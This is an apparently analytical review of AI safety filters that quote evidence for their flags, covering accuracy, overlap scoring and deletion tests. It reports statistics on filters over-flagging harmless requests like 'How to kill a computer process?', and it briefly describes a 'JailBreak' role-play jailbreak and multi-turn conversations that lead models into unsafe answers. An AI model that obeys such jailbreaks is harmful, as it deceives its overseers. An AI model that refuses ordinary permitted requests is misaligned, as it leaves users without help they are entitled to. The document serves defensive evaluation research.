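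If learning to cite improves verdicts, more word labels might improve them further. Islam and Surdeanu trained the base model with word labels on 20% of the requests, then on larger shares, up to all the labels they had. On AEGIS2.0, the F1 for whole requests was 86.86 with the fewest labels and 86.63 with the most. It also barely changed on WildGuardMix, but rose from 68.23 to 70.37 on ToxicChat. These were all in-domain tests, where the base model had shown no benefit from learning to cite. The same experiment on unfamiliar text would be more informative.

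### Why ARBITER's scores don't answer the question

ARBITER, which writes arguments for both readings of a request before giving its verdict, scores higher than LEG in almost every comparison. The middle column below shows a version that Islam and colleagues trained to write only the final record, without the arguments. Each of its scores comes from one run, while the other scores are averages of three runs.

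| Trained on | Tested on | LEG large | ARBITER without reasoning | ARBITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.54 | 83.94 | 87.23 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 79.04 | 82.81 | 84.23 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 69.98 | 71.53 | 71.81 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.59 | 81.68 | 81.85 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 87.74 | 87.95 | 89.10 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 61.67 | 71.92 | 67.98 |
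| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 78.03 | 73.74 | 78.86 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 67.52 | 70.25 | 73.39 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 78.58 | 81.25 | 82.30 |

All three columns show filters that cite evidence. Even the version without reasoning learned to quote, because the final record contains the quoted phrases as well as the label. Testing whether citing improves accuracy would require a control that is missing here, the same Llama model trained to output only the label. ARBITER's lead over LEG is also weak evidence about the effect of citing, since ARBITER has 8 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as LEG.

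It isn't clear that the reasoning helps. ARBITER differs from the model in the middle column in two ways. It writes arguments, and its training loss averages the penalty separately within each part of the output. When Islam and colleagues kept the arguments but used the ordinary loss, the model did worse than the version without reasoning in eight of nine tests. In one, the score fell from 71.92 to 49.88. They also paired the new loss with a simpler kind of reasoning that doesn't argue both sides, and that model scored within 3 points of ARBITER in eight of nine tests. They didn't test the new loss without reasoning, so the loss could account for most of ARBITER's improvement.

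Llama 3.1 AegisGuard is the closest substitute for the missing control. It is another filter with 8 billion parameters trained on AEGIS2.0, but it doesn't quote the text behind its flags. It scores 86.8 on AEGIS2.0 and 82.1 on WildGuardMix, while the citing version without reasoning scores 83.94 and 82.81. Each filter scores higher on one benchmark, and differences in training could easily explain gaps of this size.

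ARBITER gives a more direct hint. Islam and colleagues reduced the training weight on the quoted phrases to a twentieth of its normal value and kept all other weights at 1. The verdict's F1 on AEGIS2.0 development data was 88.18, compared with 88.11 at full weight. As with LEG's partial labels, accuracy on familiar text hardly depended on how strongly training emphasised the evidence.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

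XSTest has 250 harmless requests like "How to kill a computer process?" and 200 harmful ones. Islam and Surdeanu ran LEG and the label-only version on it and reported false positive rates and F1 scores, which imply the following counts.

| Trained on | Size | Harmless flagged, label-only | Harmless flagged, LEG | Harmful caught, label-only | Harmful caught, LEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | Base | 97 | 100 | 182 | 180 |
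| AEGIS2.0 | Large | 84 | 55 | 172 | 163 |
| WildGuardMix | Base | 14 | 14 | 165 | 160 |
| WildGuardMix | Large | 16 | 4 | 170 | 177 |
| ToxicChat | Base | 31 | 17 | 117 | 124 |
| ToxicChat | Large | 31 | 28 | 122 | 143 |

The strongest single result for the accuracy claim comes from the large model trained on WildGuardMix, where LEG wrongly flagged 4 harmless requests instead of 16 and also caught more of the harmful ones. Both models trained on ToxicChat also improved on both measures. The large model trained on AEGIS2.0 raised 29 fewer false alarms but missed 9 more harmful requests. The other two base models did not improve.

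The choice of training data mattered more than the word labels did. The large label-only model flagged 84 harmless requests after training on AEGIS2.0 and 16 after training on WildGuardMix. This difference is bigger than any between LEG and its control in the table.

ARBITER, trained on WildGuardMix, flagged 12 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a false positive rate of 4.8%, and caught 194 of the 200 harmful ones. Islam and colleagues conclude that it has no tendency to over-refuse. But it also flagged 38.45% of the harmless requests in AEGIS2.0. This may be partly because the two datasets define "unsafe" differently, since the version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged only 13.48% of the same requests. An operator whose rules differ from WildGuardMix's could still see the higher rate, even if the model scores well on XSTest.

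### Teaching a filter which words are innocent

The idea of training on marked words predates chatbot filters. HateXplain, a 2021 dataset of social media posts, records whether each post is hateful, offensive or normal, which group it targets and which words justify the label. Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDy*, argue that chatbot requests need more annotation than this, because many contain alarming words but ask for nothing harmful. They built a dataset of 6,011 requests in which annotators, helped by a language model after the first 1,000, marked harmful passages, the targets of the harm and passages that only look harmful. For example, "kill the lights" is labeled "harmless" in "How do I kill the lights?"

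They trained three open models on the labels alone as a control, on labels plus the harmful passages and targets, and on everything, including the harmless passages. The table shows how many harmless requests each version flagged on the hard portion of OR-Bench, and its F1 on WildGuardMix, which none of the versions was trained on.

| Model | OR-Bench flagged, labels only | OR-Bench flagged, no harmless passages | OR-Bench flagged, all passages | WildGuardMix F1, labels only | WildGuardMix F1, all passages |
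|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32% | 27% | 17% | 83 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 31% | 30% | 86 | 84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 36% | 18% | 86 | 84 |

Every model flagged fewer harmless requests after learning to cite all the passages, both harmful and harmless. Most of the improvement in Llama and Gemma came from the harmless passages. Learning to cite only the harmful passages, as most evidence-citing filters do, improved two of the models by a few points and made Gemma worse.

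This pattern is the reverse of LEG's. Piano and colleagues trained on other OR-Bench requests, so their gain is in domain. On WildGuardMix, the out-of-domain test, all three models lost 2 points. One would also expect a filter that had only become more lenient to show fewer false alarms and a slightly lower F1 elsewhere.

Two other details weaken the result. The full version learned a third label, "doubtful", for requests that look dangerous but aren't, while the label-only version had just two labels, so some of the benefit may come from the extra label rather than the marked passages. Also, the same paper's main results list the fully trained Gemma's false alarm rate on OR-Bench as 25%, not 18%, which would halve its gain.

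The experiment also shows why a label-only control is useful. Before any training, Gemma flagged 85% of the harmless OR-Bench requests. Training with all the passages reduced this to 18% or 25%, but training on labels alone reduced it to 32%. Piano and colleagues also report gains of 10 to 30 percentage points on conversations whose harmful meaning depends on earlier turns, but there they compare the trained models only with untrained ones, so we can't tell how much the marked passages contributed.

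### What citing costs in time

ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per request on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, about ten times as long as the 0.067 seconds a filter without reasoning took. Almost all of the delay comes from writing out the arguments, so it isn't a serious objection to requiring evidence. LR-GUARD, which quotes phrases without writing out the arguments, avoids most of the delay.

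LEG makes it easier to separate the time spent marking evidence from the time spent writing out reasoning, because it writes no reasoning. On an H100, its base model took 8.28 milliseconds per request and its large model took 14.57, including the time to label every word. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a label-only filter the same size as the base model, took 9.47 milliseconds. Marking words adds almost no time because it only requires one small layer on top of a network that has already processed the whole request.

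For a filter that generates text, quoting adds the time it takes to write the quoted words. In the running example, that is ten extra words, and only on flagged requests, because a safe verdict needs no quotation.

Filters can also reason more briefly. In an experiment by Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), cited by Islam and colleagues, unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to a filter's response time, while reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%. The experiment used eight processors and handled requests in batches, so its figures aren't directly comparable with ARBITER's. In *GSPR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a filter whose replies average 34 words, including its reasoning, compared with 211 for GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning filter. Their filter was also slightly more accurate on their in-domain tests, at 85.7% against 82.2%, but the two filters were trained on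 different data.

### Passing the explanation to the protected model

In all of these experiments, the filter outputs a verdict. Huang and colleagues propose an advisory arrangement in which the protected model also reads the filter's explanation. The explanation could be useful there even if it didn't improve the filter's own accuracy.

As a plain classifier, GuardAdvisor is about as accurate as the label-only filters it was compared with. Its accuracy, averaged over harmful and harmless requests, is 90.5%, compared with 90.6% for Granite Guardian and 90.4% for WildGuard. It does better than they do on harmless requests but worse on harmful ones. The test was somewhat stricter for GuardAdvisor because its explanation had to agree with its label.

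Huang and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini answer requests with and without GuardAdvisor's advice. On harmless requests containing typos, slang and similar noise, answers with advice won 63.11% of the comparisons and answers without it won 34.29%. On harmless requests that test whether a model admits its limits, answers with advice won 68.79% to 28.03%. Poor advice can make answers worse. When GPT-4o wrote the advice for the noisy requests, answers without advice won 59.08% of the time.

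Both sets of requests were harmless, so these results don't show that advice makes answers to dangerous requests safer. The evidence that it reduces needless refusals is limited to two worked examples, one asking for romantic fiction and the other about reproductive health. The advice is free text with no quotation, and the main comparison doesn't test giving the protected model only the label. An obvious next experiment would compare a bare label, a free-text warning and a quoted passage as advice.

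The arrangement adds 2% to 10% to the total response time, depending on how many requests are harmful. When harmful requests are rare, most of the extra time comes from the filter's check, which takes about 22 milliseconds per request. When one request in ten is harmful, most of it comes from the protected model answering each flagged request a second time.

GuardAdvisor first learned to imitate labels and explanations, after which it got only 69% of harmless requests right. A second stage of training with more varied and better balanced data raised this to 95%, while its accuracy on harmful requests fell from 98% to 86%. Learning to explain its verdicts had not stopped it from over-flagging, and the change in training data affected its results more than word labels or marked passages affected those of any filter above.

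### Larger models

The models in the label-only comparisons range from 86 million to 9 billion parameters, and the results show no trend with size that could be extrapolated to larger models. LEG's average out-of-domain gain is 2.8 points at both of its model sizes. In the experiment by Piano and colleagues, false alarms fell by 15 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and at most 14 points for the 9-billion-parameter model.

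The strongest models may benefit less from this training. A small encoder can learn from GPT-4o-mini which words matter, but a leading model lacks a much stronger model to learn from, and it may already distinguish killing a process from killing a person. Size alone did not guarantee this ability in 2024. Without special training, GPT-4o-mini flagged 87% of the harmless requests on the hard portion of OR-Bench, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, flagged half. Current models are far more capable, and these experiments don't show how much they could still improve.

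The experiments also don't test the simplest way to get evidence from a large model, which is to tell it to quote the offending words before judging them. LEG labels the request and its words in parallel, while ARBITER and the filters that Piano and colleagues trained give the label first, so quoting can't affect the verdict on that request in any of them. A model that had to find a quotation before deciding might drop a flag it couldn't support, or miss a threat that no single passage contains. To find out which happens more often, a developer could run one model on the same requests in both orders and compare its false alarms and misses.

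## Comparisons with annotated evidence: does the filter point to the right words?

Researchers check whether a filter cites sensible evidence by comparing its citations with the words that a person or another model has already marked as offending in the same text. The overlap measures plausibility, but it takes a deletion test to show whether the cited words caused the decision. Published scores range from roughly 10 to 80 out of 100, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers measured the overlap.

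### Token F1 on the running example

The usual measure is token F1:

token F1 = 2 × (shared words) ÷ (words cited + words marked)

The score runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. It is high only when the filter cites most of the marked words and little else. It ignores word order and position.

Suppose an annotator marks the ten words from "I know" to "leaving" in the running example. Different citations would then score as follows.

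| Cited evidence | Words cited | Words shared | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten words | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| The same ten words and "my ex" | 12 | 10 | 0.91 |
| The whole message | 17 | 10 | 0.74 |
| "she will regret leaving" | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |
| "veiled threat against former partner" | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "my ex" | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Because the message is short, citing all of it scores higher than citing only the clearest part of the threat, even though it doesn't show where the threat is. If the same ten words were in a reasoning trace of 1,000 words, citing the whole trace would score 0.02. A test on short requests should therefore include a dummy filter that cites every word, as a baseline for judging a score such as 0.7.

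The measure also reflects agreement with the annotator more than usefulness. Adding "my ex" shows a reviewer who will receive the message but lowers the score. The correct paraphrase scores zero because it shares no words with the original. Two competent annotators could disagree about where the threat begins. If one marked ten words and the other only the last four, their agreement would score 0.57, so a filter's score is hard to interpret without a figure for how closely annotators agree.

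### TRACE: good verdicts, very low overlap

Wu and colleagues made this comparison with filters that companies have already released. They drew 1,993 requests in English and Chinese from two existing collections. The harmful requests came from S-Eval, covered nine risk categories and included versions rewritten with ten attack strategies. The harmless ones came from real conversations in WildChat. Four small models then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each request. Two were Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the other two were copies edited to suppress refusals, which ensured a supply of harmful answers. After discarding incomplete outputs, the researchers had 5,000 sets of request, trace and answer.

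Three larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5, labelled each part safe or unsafe and quoted evidence for the label. The majority decided the label, and a quotation was kept only if it came from a model in that majority and passed the exact-match check. People annotated the items left without a quotation. Human annotators also rechecked 1,000 items, and their agreement with the benchmark's labels was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. There is no matching figure for the quoted evidence, so it isn't clear how closely two people would agree on which words to quote.

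Only four of the 18 filters tested explain their verdicts, and they come from three families. Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard are both from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives F1 for the verdicts and token F1 for the evidence, both out of 100.

| Filter | Request: verdict | Request: evidence | Trace: verdict | Trace: evidence | Answer: verdict | Answer: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
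| Octopus (14B) | 82.6 | 9.5 | 80.1 | 14.6 | 82.5 | 13.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.0 | 10.7 | 79.6 | 12.6 | 81.4 | 9.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B) | 88.2 | 10.5 | 76.6 | 13.1 | 81.7 | 12.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 11.7 | 84.3 | 14.9 | 86.1 | 13.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that current filters have difficulty extracting the evidence for their own judgments. They may be right, but the scoring method could also explain the low scores. These filters produce free-text explanations, and the paper doesn't describe extracting quotations from them. If the researchers scored the whole explanation, even a good one would score badly. For instance, an invented explanation of the running example might read, "The user wants to send a message implying that someone is watching a former partner and that she will suffer for ending the relationship". It is accurate, but only "and", "she" and "will"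 of its 24 words also appear in the marked passage, which gives it a token F1 of 0.18, slightly above every evidence score in the table.

The scores fit this suspicion. The larger YuFeng-XGuard has 13 times as many parameters as the smaller one but scores less than 2 points higher on evidence. All four filters also score higher on traces than on requests, though traces are harder to judge. Traces tend to be longer, and longer passages share more common words with any explanation.

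In one of the paper's failure cases, an explanation identifies the right passage but still scores badly. The request opens with instructions for the model to become a character called "JailBreak" that has no restrictions, and the annotators marked those instructions. YuFeng-XGuard's explanation mentions both the unrestricted character and the attempt to get round safety rules, then concludes that the request is safe. The filter therefore failed at judging the passage rather than at locating it.

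Safe texts can also lower the scores, because the published formula averages over every item and any explanation scores zero when the marked evidence is empty. The annotating models were told to return an empty list of evidence for safe requests, but not for safe traces or answers, and one of the paper's examples has evidence marked in a safe request. About 57% of the requests are unsafe. If all the others had empty evidence, the highest possible average would be about 57, and YuFeng-XGuard's 11.7 on requests would correspond to roughly 20 on the unsafe ones. That is still low, so safe texts can't account for most of the shortfall.

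TRACE is therefore good evidence that an operator can't treat these filters' ordinary explanations as quotations, but weaker evidence that the filters overlook the offending words. Since gpt-oss-safeguard follows written instructions, a researcher could settle whether it overlooks them by telling it to return exact quotations and scoring only those.

The filters show a clearer weakness when they have to name the type of risk in a request. The larger YuFeng-XGuard scores 53.2 on this task and gpt-oss-safeguard scores 62.3, although both score above 86 on the verdict. The right words to quote depend on the rule, so a filter that picks the wrong rule may also quote the wrong words.

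### Filters that learned to mark words

LEG and ARBITER score far higher, but on a different test, in which every word has a label and F1 measures how well a method finds the words labelled unsafe. A safe request can lower the score only if the method marks words in it. The table gives results from Islam and Surdeanu, Islam and colleagues, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* for methods trained and tested on the same dataset. The first four rows use the same large encoder.

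| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Encoder trained on word labels only | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| LEG large | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| ARBITER | 76.4 | 78.1 | 66.7 |
| LR-GUARD | 77.7 | 78.2 | 65.7 |

LIME and SHAP explain a classifier trained without word-level labels, so they have little chance of matching an annotator's habits. Islam and Surdeanu conclude from the low scores that explaining a finished classifier works less well. That holds only for plausibility, since SHAP would score zero on the running example if it correctly exposed a classifier that reacted to "ex".

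In the third row, LEG, which learns to judge whole requests as well as words, scores 5 to 20 points higher at finding the marked words than an encoder trained on words alone. LEG's special loss probably isn't the reason, because removing it changed the large model's word scores by less than half a point in these three tests. Learning to judge thus seems to improve citing more reliably than learning to cite improves judging, which is the effect described in the accuracy claim. The benefit did not always carry over to unfamiliar text. After training on ToxicChat, LEG large scored only 38.1 on WildGuardMix, compared with 47.9 for the encoder trained on words alone and 62.7 for ARBITER.

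These filters may score so much higher than those in TRACE because of differences in their practice at quoting, the source of the labels and the length of the marked passages.

Training clearly helps a model find the right words. ARBITER's written arguments add little on familiar text, since the version trained to output only the label and phrases scored between 69 and 79 on the three datasets. But GPT-4o-mini beat the TRACE scores without special training. It scored between 51 and 55 when Islam and Surdeanu asked it to list the unsafe words in requests that a person had marked. The texts and scoring differ from TRACE's, but the gap is large enough to suggest that asking for words instead of an explanation accounts for much of it.

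The scores in the table are inflated because GPT-4o-mini's word labels are used for both training and testing, so a filter can do well by learning that model's labeling patterns. The labels also probably leave out many of the hardest requests. The human annotator marked 50 requests from each dataset, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.44. Against the annotator's marks, LEG large scored 66.1 on AEGIS2.0, 58.4 on WildGuardMix and 50.4 on ToxicChat, which is 13 to 18 points lower than in the table. These lower scores better indicate how a reviewer would judge LEG's citations, though they rest on one person's view of 150 requests.

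Islam and Surdeanu also retrained LEG on words that three open models had unanimously marked as unsafe. Measured against the same human marks, LEG large's scores fell to 52.1, 40.6 and 26.7. The design was the same, so changing the source of the labels lowered the scores by 14 to 24 points.

The length of the marked passage affects token F1, even when two annotators find the same problem. GPT-4o-mini tends to mark "kill" where the person marked "kill someone", which scores 0.67, and "harm" where the person marked "cause harm to others", which scores 0.40. TRACE's evidence consists of continuous quotations, some of them several sentences long, so a filter trained to mark keywords would match it poorly. These numbers therefore don't support ranking LEG against YuFeng-XGuard. A fair comparison would give both filters the same texts and the same instruction to quote, and score them against the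 same human marks.

### Harm that no passage contains

Some low scores come from the type of violation rather than from the filter or the measure. LEG's base model, trained on WildGuardMix, scored 47.7 on the words behind copyright violations, compared with 67.6 or more in each of the other 13 categories. Its verdicts on copyright requests were much better. This is probably because no word in "write out the full text of this novel" is harmful. The request breaks a rule because someone owns the novel, which isn't stated in the request.

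Implied threats raise a similar problem, as in the running example, which depends on "my ex." A request written in a cipher, which most filters judge badly, contains no readable words to quote.

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) isolates harm that arises only when an image and a written request are combined. A test item qualified only if two annotators agreed that each part was harmless alone and that one pairing was unsafe. An annotator asked to mark the harmful text in such an item would have to mark nothing or mark harmless words.

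In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) built a collection of synthetic conversations in which a user leads a model into an unsafe answer over several turns. To find the evidence, they replaced one message, or part of one, with neutral text and reran the conversation. If the score for unsafe behaviour fell by at least 0.25, they marked the replaced text as evidence. In 579 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations, no single replacement lowered the score that much.

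Many of those 579 conversations may not have been unsafe. Two human annotators checked 182 held-out conversations and agreed that 117 were at least partly unsafe. They confirmed 84.2% of the conversations that had a single stretch of strong evidence, but only 41.9% of those without such a stretch. About 36 of the 117 confirmed cases, or three in ten, therefore had no single stretch to cite. Some of these may have had two stretches, either of which was enough on its own. Replacing one stretch at a time would miss both.

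Subramanian and colleagues also trained a model, MTAG-Probe, to find the evidence. Its F1 score was 91.5 for choosing the right words within a message but only 63.6 for choosing the right message. When the researchers reworded the user's messages, the score for messages fell by 15 points and the score for words by only 3. A filter can evidently detect an unsafe conversation without finding the messages that make it unsafe. A version of MTAG-Probe that read each message without the rest of the conversation was slightly better at detecting unsafe conversations but 11 points worse at picking out the messages responsible.

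### What an evidence requirement should ask for

Requiring one continuous quotation per flag would work badly in these cases. For the running example, a better record would list "my ex", "I know where she parks" and "she will regret leaving" as separate quotations, identify the recipient as a former partner, and name the rule against harassment. A reviewer would then only have to judge whether the three passages together break that rule.

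*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) uses a similar format for requests that combine text and images. Its annotators pair each marked passage or region of an image with the fact it establishes, the condition that makes the fact matter and the rule that applies. They also record whether evidence is present, absent or uncertain. In the copyright example, a filter using this format could quote the novel's title and state that the book is still in copyright. A reviewer could then check the copyright status, which the quotation alone would not include.

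For harm spread over several turns, the record should quote each relevant message and give its position. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations with images, sensibly lets its judges use earlier messages that change the meaning of the current one, but forbids them from treating something the user revealed later as if it had been known at the time. Without that restriction, a filter could make an early, innocent question look like proof of a plan the user mentioned only afterwards.

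A filter could handle most of the cases above by citing several passages and stating the context. For the rest, such as a text whose harm lies in its overall effect, the filter would have to report that no passage is sufficient and explain why. It is harder to decide whether a requirement should allow such flags.

The main argument for allowing flags without quotations is that a filter forced to quote will usually find something to quote. Subramanian and colleagues asked two kinds of language model to point to evidence in conversations with no marked evidence. The model that had taken part in the conversation cited some in 99% of cases, and a separate safety judge did so in 95%. MTAG-Probe, whose training included conversations with no evidence, did so in 29%. If "none" isn't an acceptable answer, reviewers will receive irrelevant quotations that look like real evidence. Dropping every flag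 without a quotation would instead let through harm that any careful reader would recognise.

However, a filter could use the exception whenever its evidence is weak, leaving users and auditors no better off than with a score-only filter. Flags without a quotation may also be wrong more often, as the human checks of the conversations suggest. If a filter had flagged all 182 held-out conversations, the annotators would have confirmed 64% of the flags. Keeping only the flags with evidence in a single stretch of text would have raised this to 84%, but missed 36 of the 117 real cases. A working system would probably face the same trade-off, but the exact figures won't carry over because the conversations are synthetic and the evidence comes from replacement tests, not from a filter's own citations.

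Those numbers are a reason to allow flags without a quotation but handle them differently. An operator could send them to a human reviewer before taking any action against an account, and publish how common they are and how often reviewers overturn them. A sudden rise in these flags would suggest that the filter was omitting quotations it could have supplied. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, has a similar category. It marks a run "Inconclusive" when its checks find no sign of unsafe behaviour but the records are too incomplete to establish safety. A filter that detects possible harm but can't quote it could also report "Inconclusive" and leave the decision to a reviewer.

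## Deletion tests: did the cited words drive the decision?

A filter can cite the words an annotator would mark and still have flagged the request for another reason. Researchers check for this by deleting parts of the request and running the filter again. If the cited words drove the decision, the filter should lose most of its confidence when they are deleted and keep most of it when everything else is deleted.

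### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a measure for each of these expectations:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the cited evidence, and m is the model's probability for the label it gave the full text. A faithful citation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes their scores easy to misread.

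Suppose a filter flags the running example for harassment and cites "she will regret leaving". The confidence values below are invented.

| What the filter reads | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The full request | 0.95 |
| The request without the four cited words | 0.40 |
| Only the four cited words | 0.85 |
| The request without four other words, chosen at random | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40, or 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.85, or 0.10. The last row controls for the drop in confidence that any deletion causes. Deleting four random words lowers the confidence by only 0.05, so about 0.50 of the fall is specific to the cited words. If the random deletion had lowered the confidence to 0.45, a comprehensiveness of 0.55 would be weak evidence that the cited words drove the decision, because deleting other words would have had almost the same effect. A tester should average over many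 random deletions, since a single one might remove "ex" or "parks".

The test would expose the faulty filter that reacts only to "ex" but cites "she will regret leaving". Its confidence would stay near 0.95 when the cited words were removed and fall sharply when it was given only those words. Together, the two measures distinguish four situations.

| Without the cited words | With only the cited words | Likely explanation |
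|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls | Confidence holds | The decision depended mainly on the cited words |
| Confidence holds | Confidence holds | The cited words are enough, but so is another passage |
| Confidence falls | Confidence falls | The cited words matter only in combination with others |
| Confidence holds | Confidence falls | The decision depended on other words |

Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness penalises long citations. A filter that cited the whole request would get a perfect sufficiency of zero and the highest comprehensiveness it could reach. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) suggests removing random shares of the cited words and measuring how quickly the scores get worse. If the remaining words are still sufficient even after many are removed, the citation probably contains padding or repetition.

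Comparisons between filters also need to account for starting confidence, because a filter that starts at 0.60 can't fall by 0.80. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the fall depends on starting confidence in a system that detects pedestrians in images, and compares only cases where starting confidence is similar. Filters also differ in how much confidence they keep on an empty text. Carton and colleagues measure how far each model's confidence falls when all the text is removed, and divide comprehensiveness by that fall. If the filter above gave an empty text 0.30, its largest possible fall would be 0.65, and its comprehensiveness of 0.55 would be 85% of that.

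### LEG and ARBITER under deletion

Islam and Surdeanu took the words that LEG marked as unsafe and ranked them by LEG's confidence in each one. They then masked the top one, two or three words and measured the F1 of LEG's verdicts on the altered requests. Islam and colleagues took harmful requests that ARBITER had correctly flagged, deleted the phrases it quoted, and recorded the average probability it then gave to "unsafe", which had been 0.99 before any deletion. The table shows the results for LEG's large model and for ARBITER.

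| Trained on | Tested on | LEG F1, full request | LEG F1, three words masked | ARBITER, first phrase deleted | ARBITER, all phrases deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.75 | 37.80 | 0.542 | 0.192 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 78.68 | 61.86 | 0.769 | 0.392 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.18 | 38.48 | 0.567 | 0.316 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.56 | 47.05 | 0.611 | 0.269 |
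| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 87.97 | 77.68 | 0.877 | 0.561 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 63.55 | 45.95 | 0.619 | 0.362 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 76.38 | 23.03 | 0.469 | 0.221 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 63.81 | 33.73 | 0.737 | 0.425 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 79.76 | 56.84 | 0.642 | 0.428 |

Some of these drops are large. If 90% of LEG's flags were correct both before and after masking, the drop from 87.75 to 37.8 would mean that it caught about 86% of the harmful requests before masking and 24% after. ARBITER's comprehensiveness with all phrases deleted ranges from 0.439 to 0.808. Although ARBITER writes its label before its quotation, these results are evidence that the label depended on the quoted words in the request.

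Both filters give their weakest results when they are trained and tested on WildGuardMix. LEG loses only about 10 points there, and ARBITER's average probability of "unsafe" is still 0.561 after all its evidence is deleted. The harm in these requests may be spread across more of the text. On AEGIS2.0, deleting the first phrase lowers the confidence of the ARBITER version trained on that dataset by 0.458, and deleting the third lowers it by only another 0.072. On WildGuardMix, deleting each of the first three phrases lowers confidence by about 0.12.

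If ARBITER's individual probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.561 means that it still flagged more than half of these requests after all the cited evidence was deleted. The remaining text may still be harmful, in which case ARBITER cited some good evidence but left some out, or it may be harmless, in which case ARBITER is reacting to something it didn't cite. Someone would have to read the shortened requests to find out, and the paper doesn't report that anyone did.

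Both papers conclude that the citations are faithful, but neither includes a random-deletion control or a sufficiency test. Much of the effect would probably remain after accounting for random deletion. DeYoung and colleagues included a random control when they tested LIME and other attribution methods. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187 and that of randomly chosen words was 0.058. On pairs of short sentences, the figures were 0.437 and 0.081. The models and tasks were different, but the effect of random deletion was far smaller than it would need to be to explain ARBITER's results.

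The control has to remove as much text as the deletion it is compared with. Phrases cover more text than single words, so *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) fixes the number of tokens that can be removed for every explanation and removes the same number, on average, in its random baseline. LEG's three words and ARBITER's three phrases are different amounts of text, so their results don't show which filter cites more faithfully.

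### When deletion removes the harm

The main objection to these tests is that deleting the cited words may make the request harmless. For example, LEG's training labels mark "hack" and "steal personal data" in the request "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". Without those words, the request reads "Tell me how to into an account and", which any accurate filter should stop flagging. A person who had never seen LEG could therefore pick words that passed the test just as well.

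The objection is especially serious for the F1 figures, because Islam and Surdeanu don't mention relabelling the masked requests. If a request keeps its "unsafe" label after masking removes everything unsafe in it, a filter that correctly calls the remainder safe is marked wrong, and the lower F1 then counts as evidence of faithfulness.

Deleting random words as a control doesn't resolve this objection, because those words are usually harmless and the harm usually remains. How much the objection matters depends on who is using the citation. A user who wants to rewrite a request needs to know which words to change, and a large fall in the filter's confidence is good evidence that changing the cited words will help. An auditor is looking for faults in the filter, which the test can miss.

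Suppose a filter flags a request only if it contains both a threat and the word "ex", but always cites only the threat. Deleting the threat lowers the filter's confidence, so its comprehensiveness is high on every request it flags. But it lets through the same threat against a landlord, and its citations don't reveal this. A sufficiency test would expose the problem, because the filter would lose confidence when given the threat without "ex". Replacing "my ex" with "my landlord" in a flagged request would also expose it. The request would still be a threat, so a filter that drops the flag must have been relying on "ex".

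False flags allow a similar check. "How to kill a computer process?" is harmless with or without "kill", so a filter that flags the question but withdraws the flag when the word is deleted was probably reacting to the word rather than the question's meaning. Auditors most need faithful evidence for false flags, but Islam and colleagues left them out of their test. They could have gotten plenty by running AEGIS2.0 through the version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix.

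One more control would be easy to run with LEG. A researcher could mask the words LEG cited and run the Prompt Baseline, LEG's label-only counterpart, on the masked text. If the baseline's F1 fell as far as LEG's, the test would mostly be measuring how harmful those words are. A clearly larger fall for LEG would suggest that sharing an encoder ties its citations to its verdicts.

### Unnatural text

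Deleting words also produces text unlike the filter's training data. Without "she will regret leaving", the running example breaks off at "she parks and". The filter's confidence may drop because the threat is gone or because the fragment is incoherent. The filter may instead flag the garbled text as an attempt at evasion, which would hide a real dependence on the deleted words.

One reply is to replace the cited words with neutral ones, so that the message ends "and she will enjoy the concert". Subramanian and colleagues used neutral replacements when they searched conversations for evidence. Replacement produces a normal sentence but usually removes the harm, just as deletion does, so the main objection still applies.

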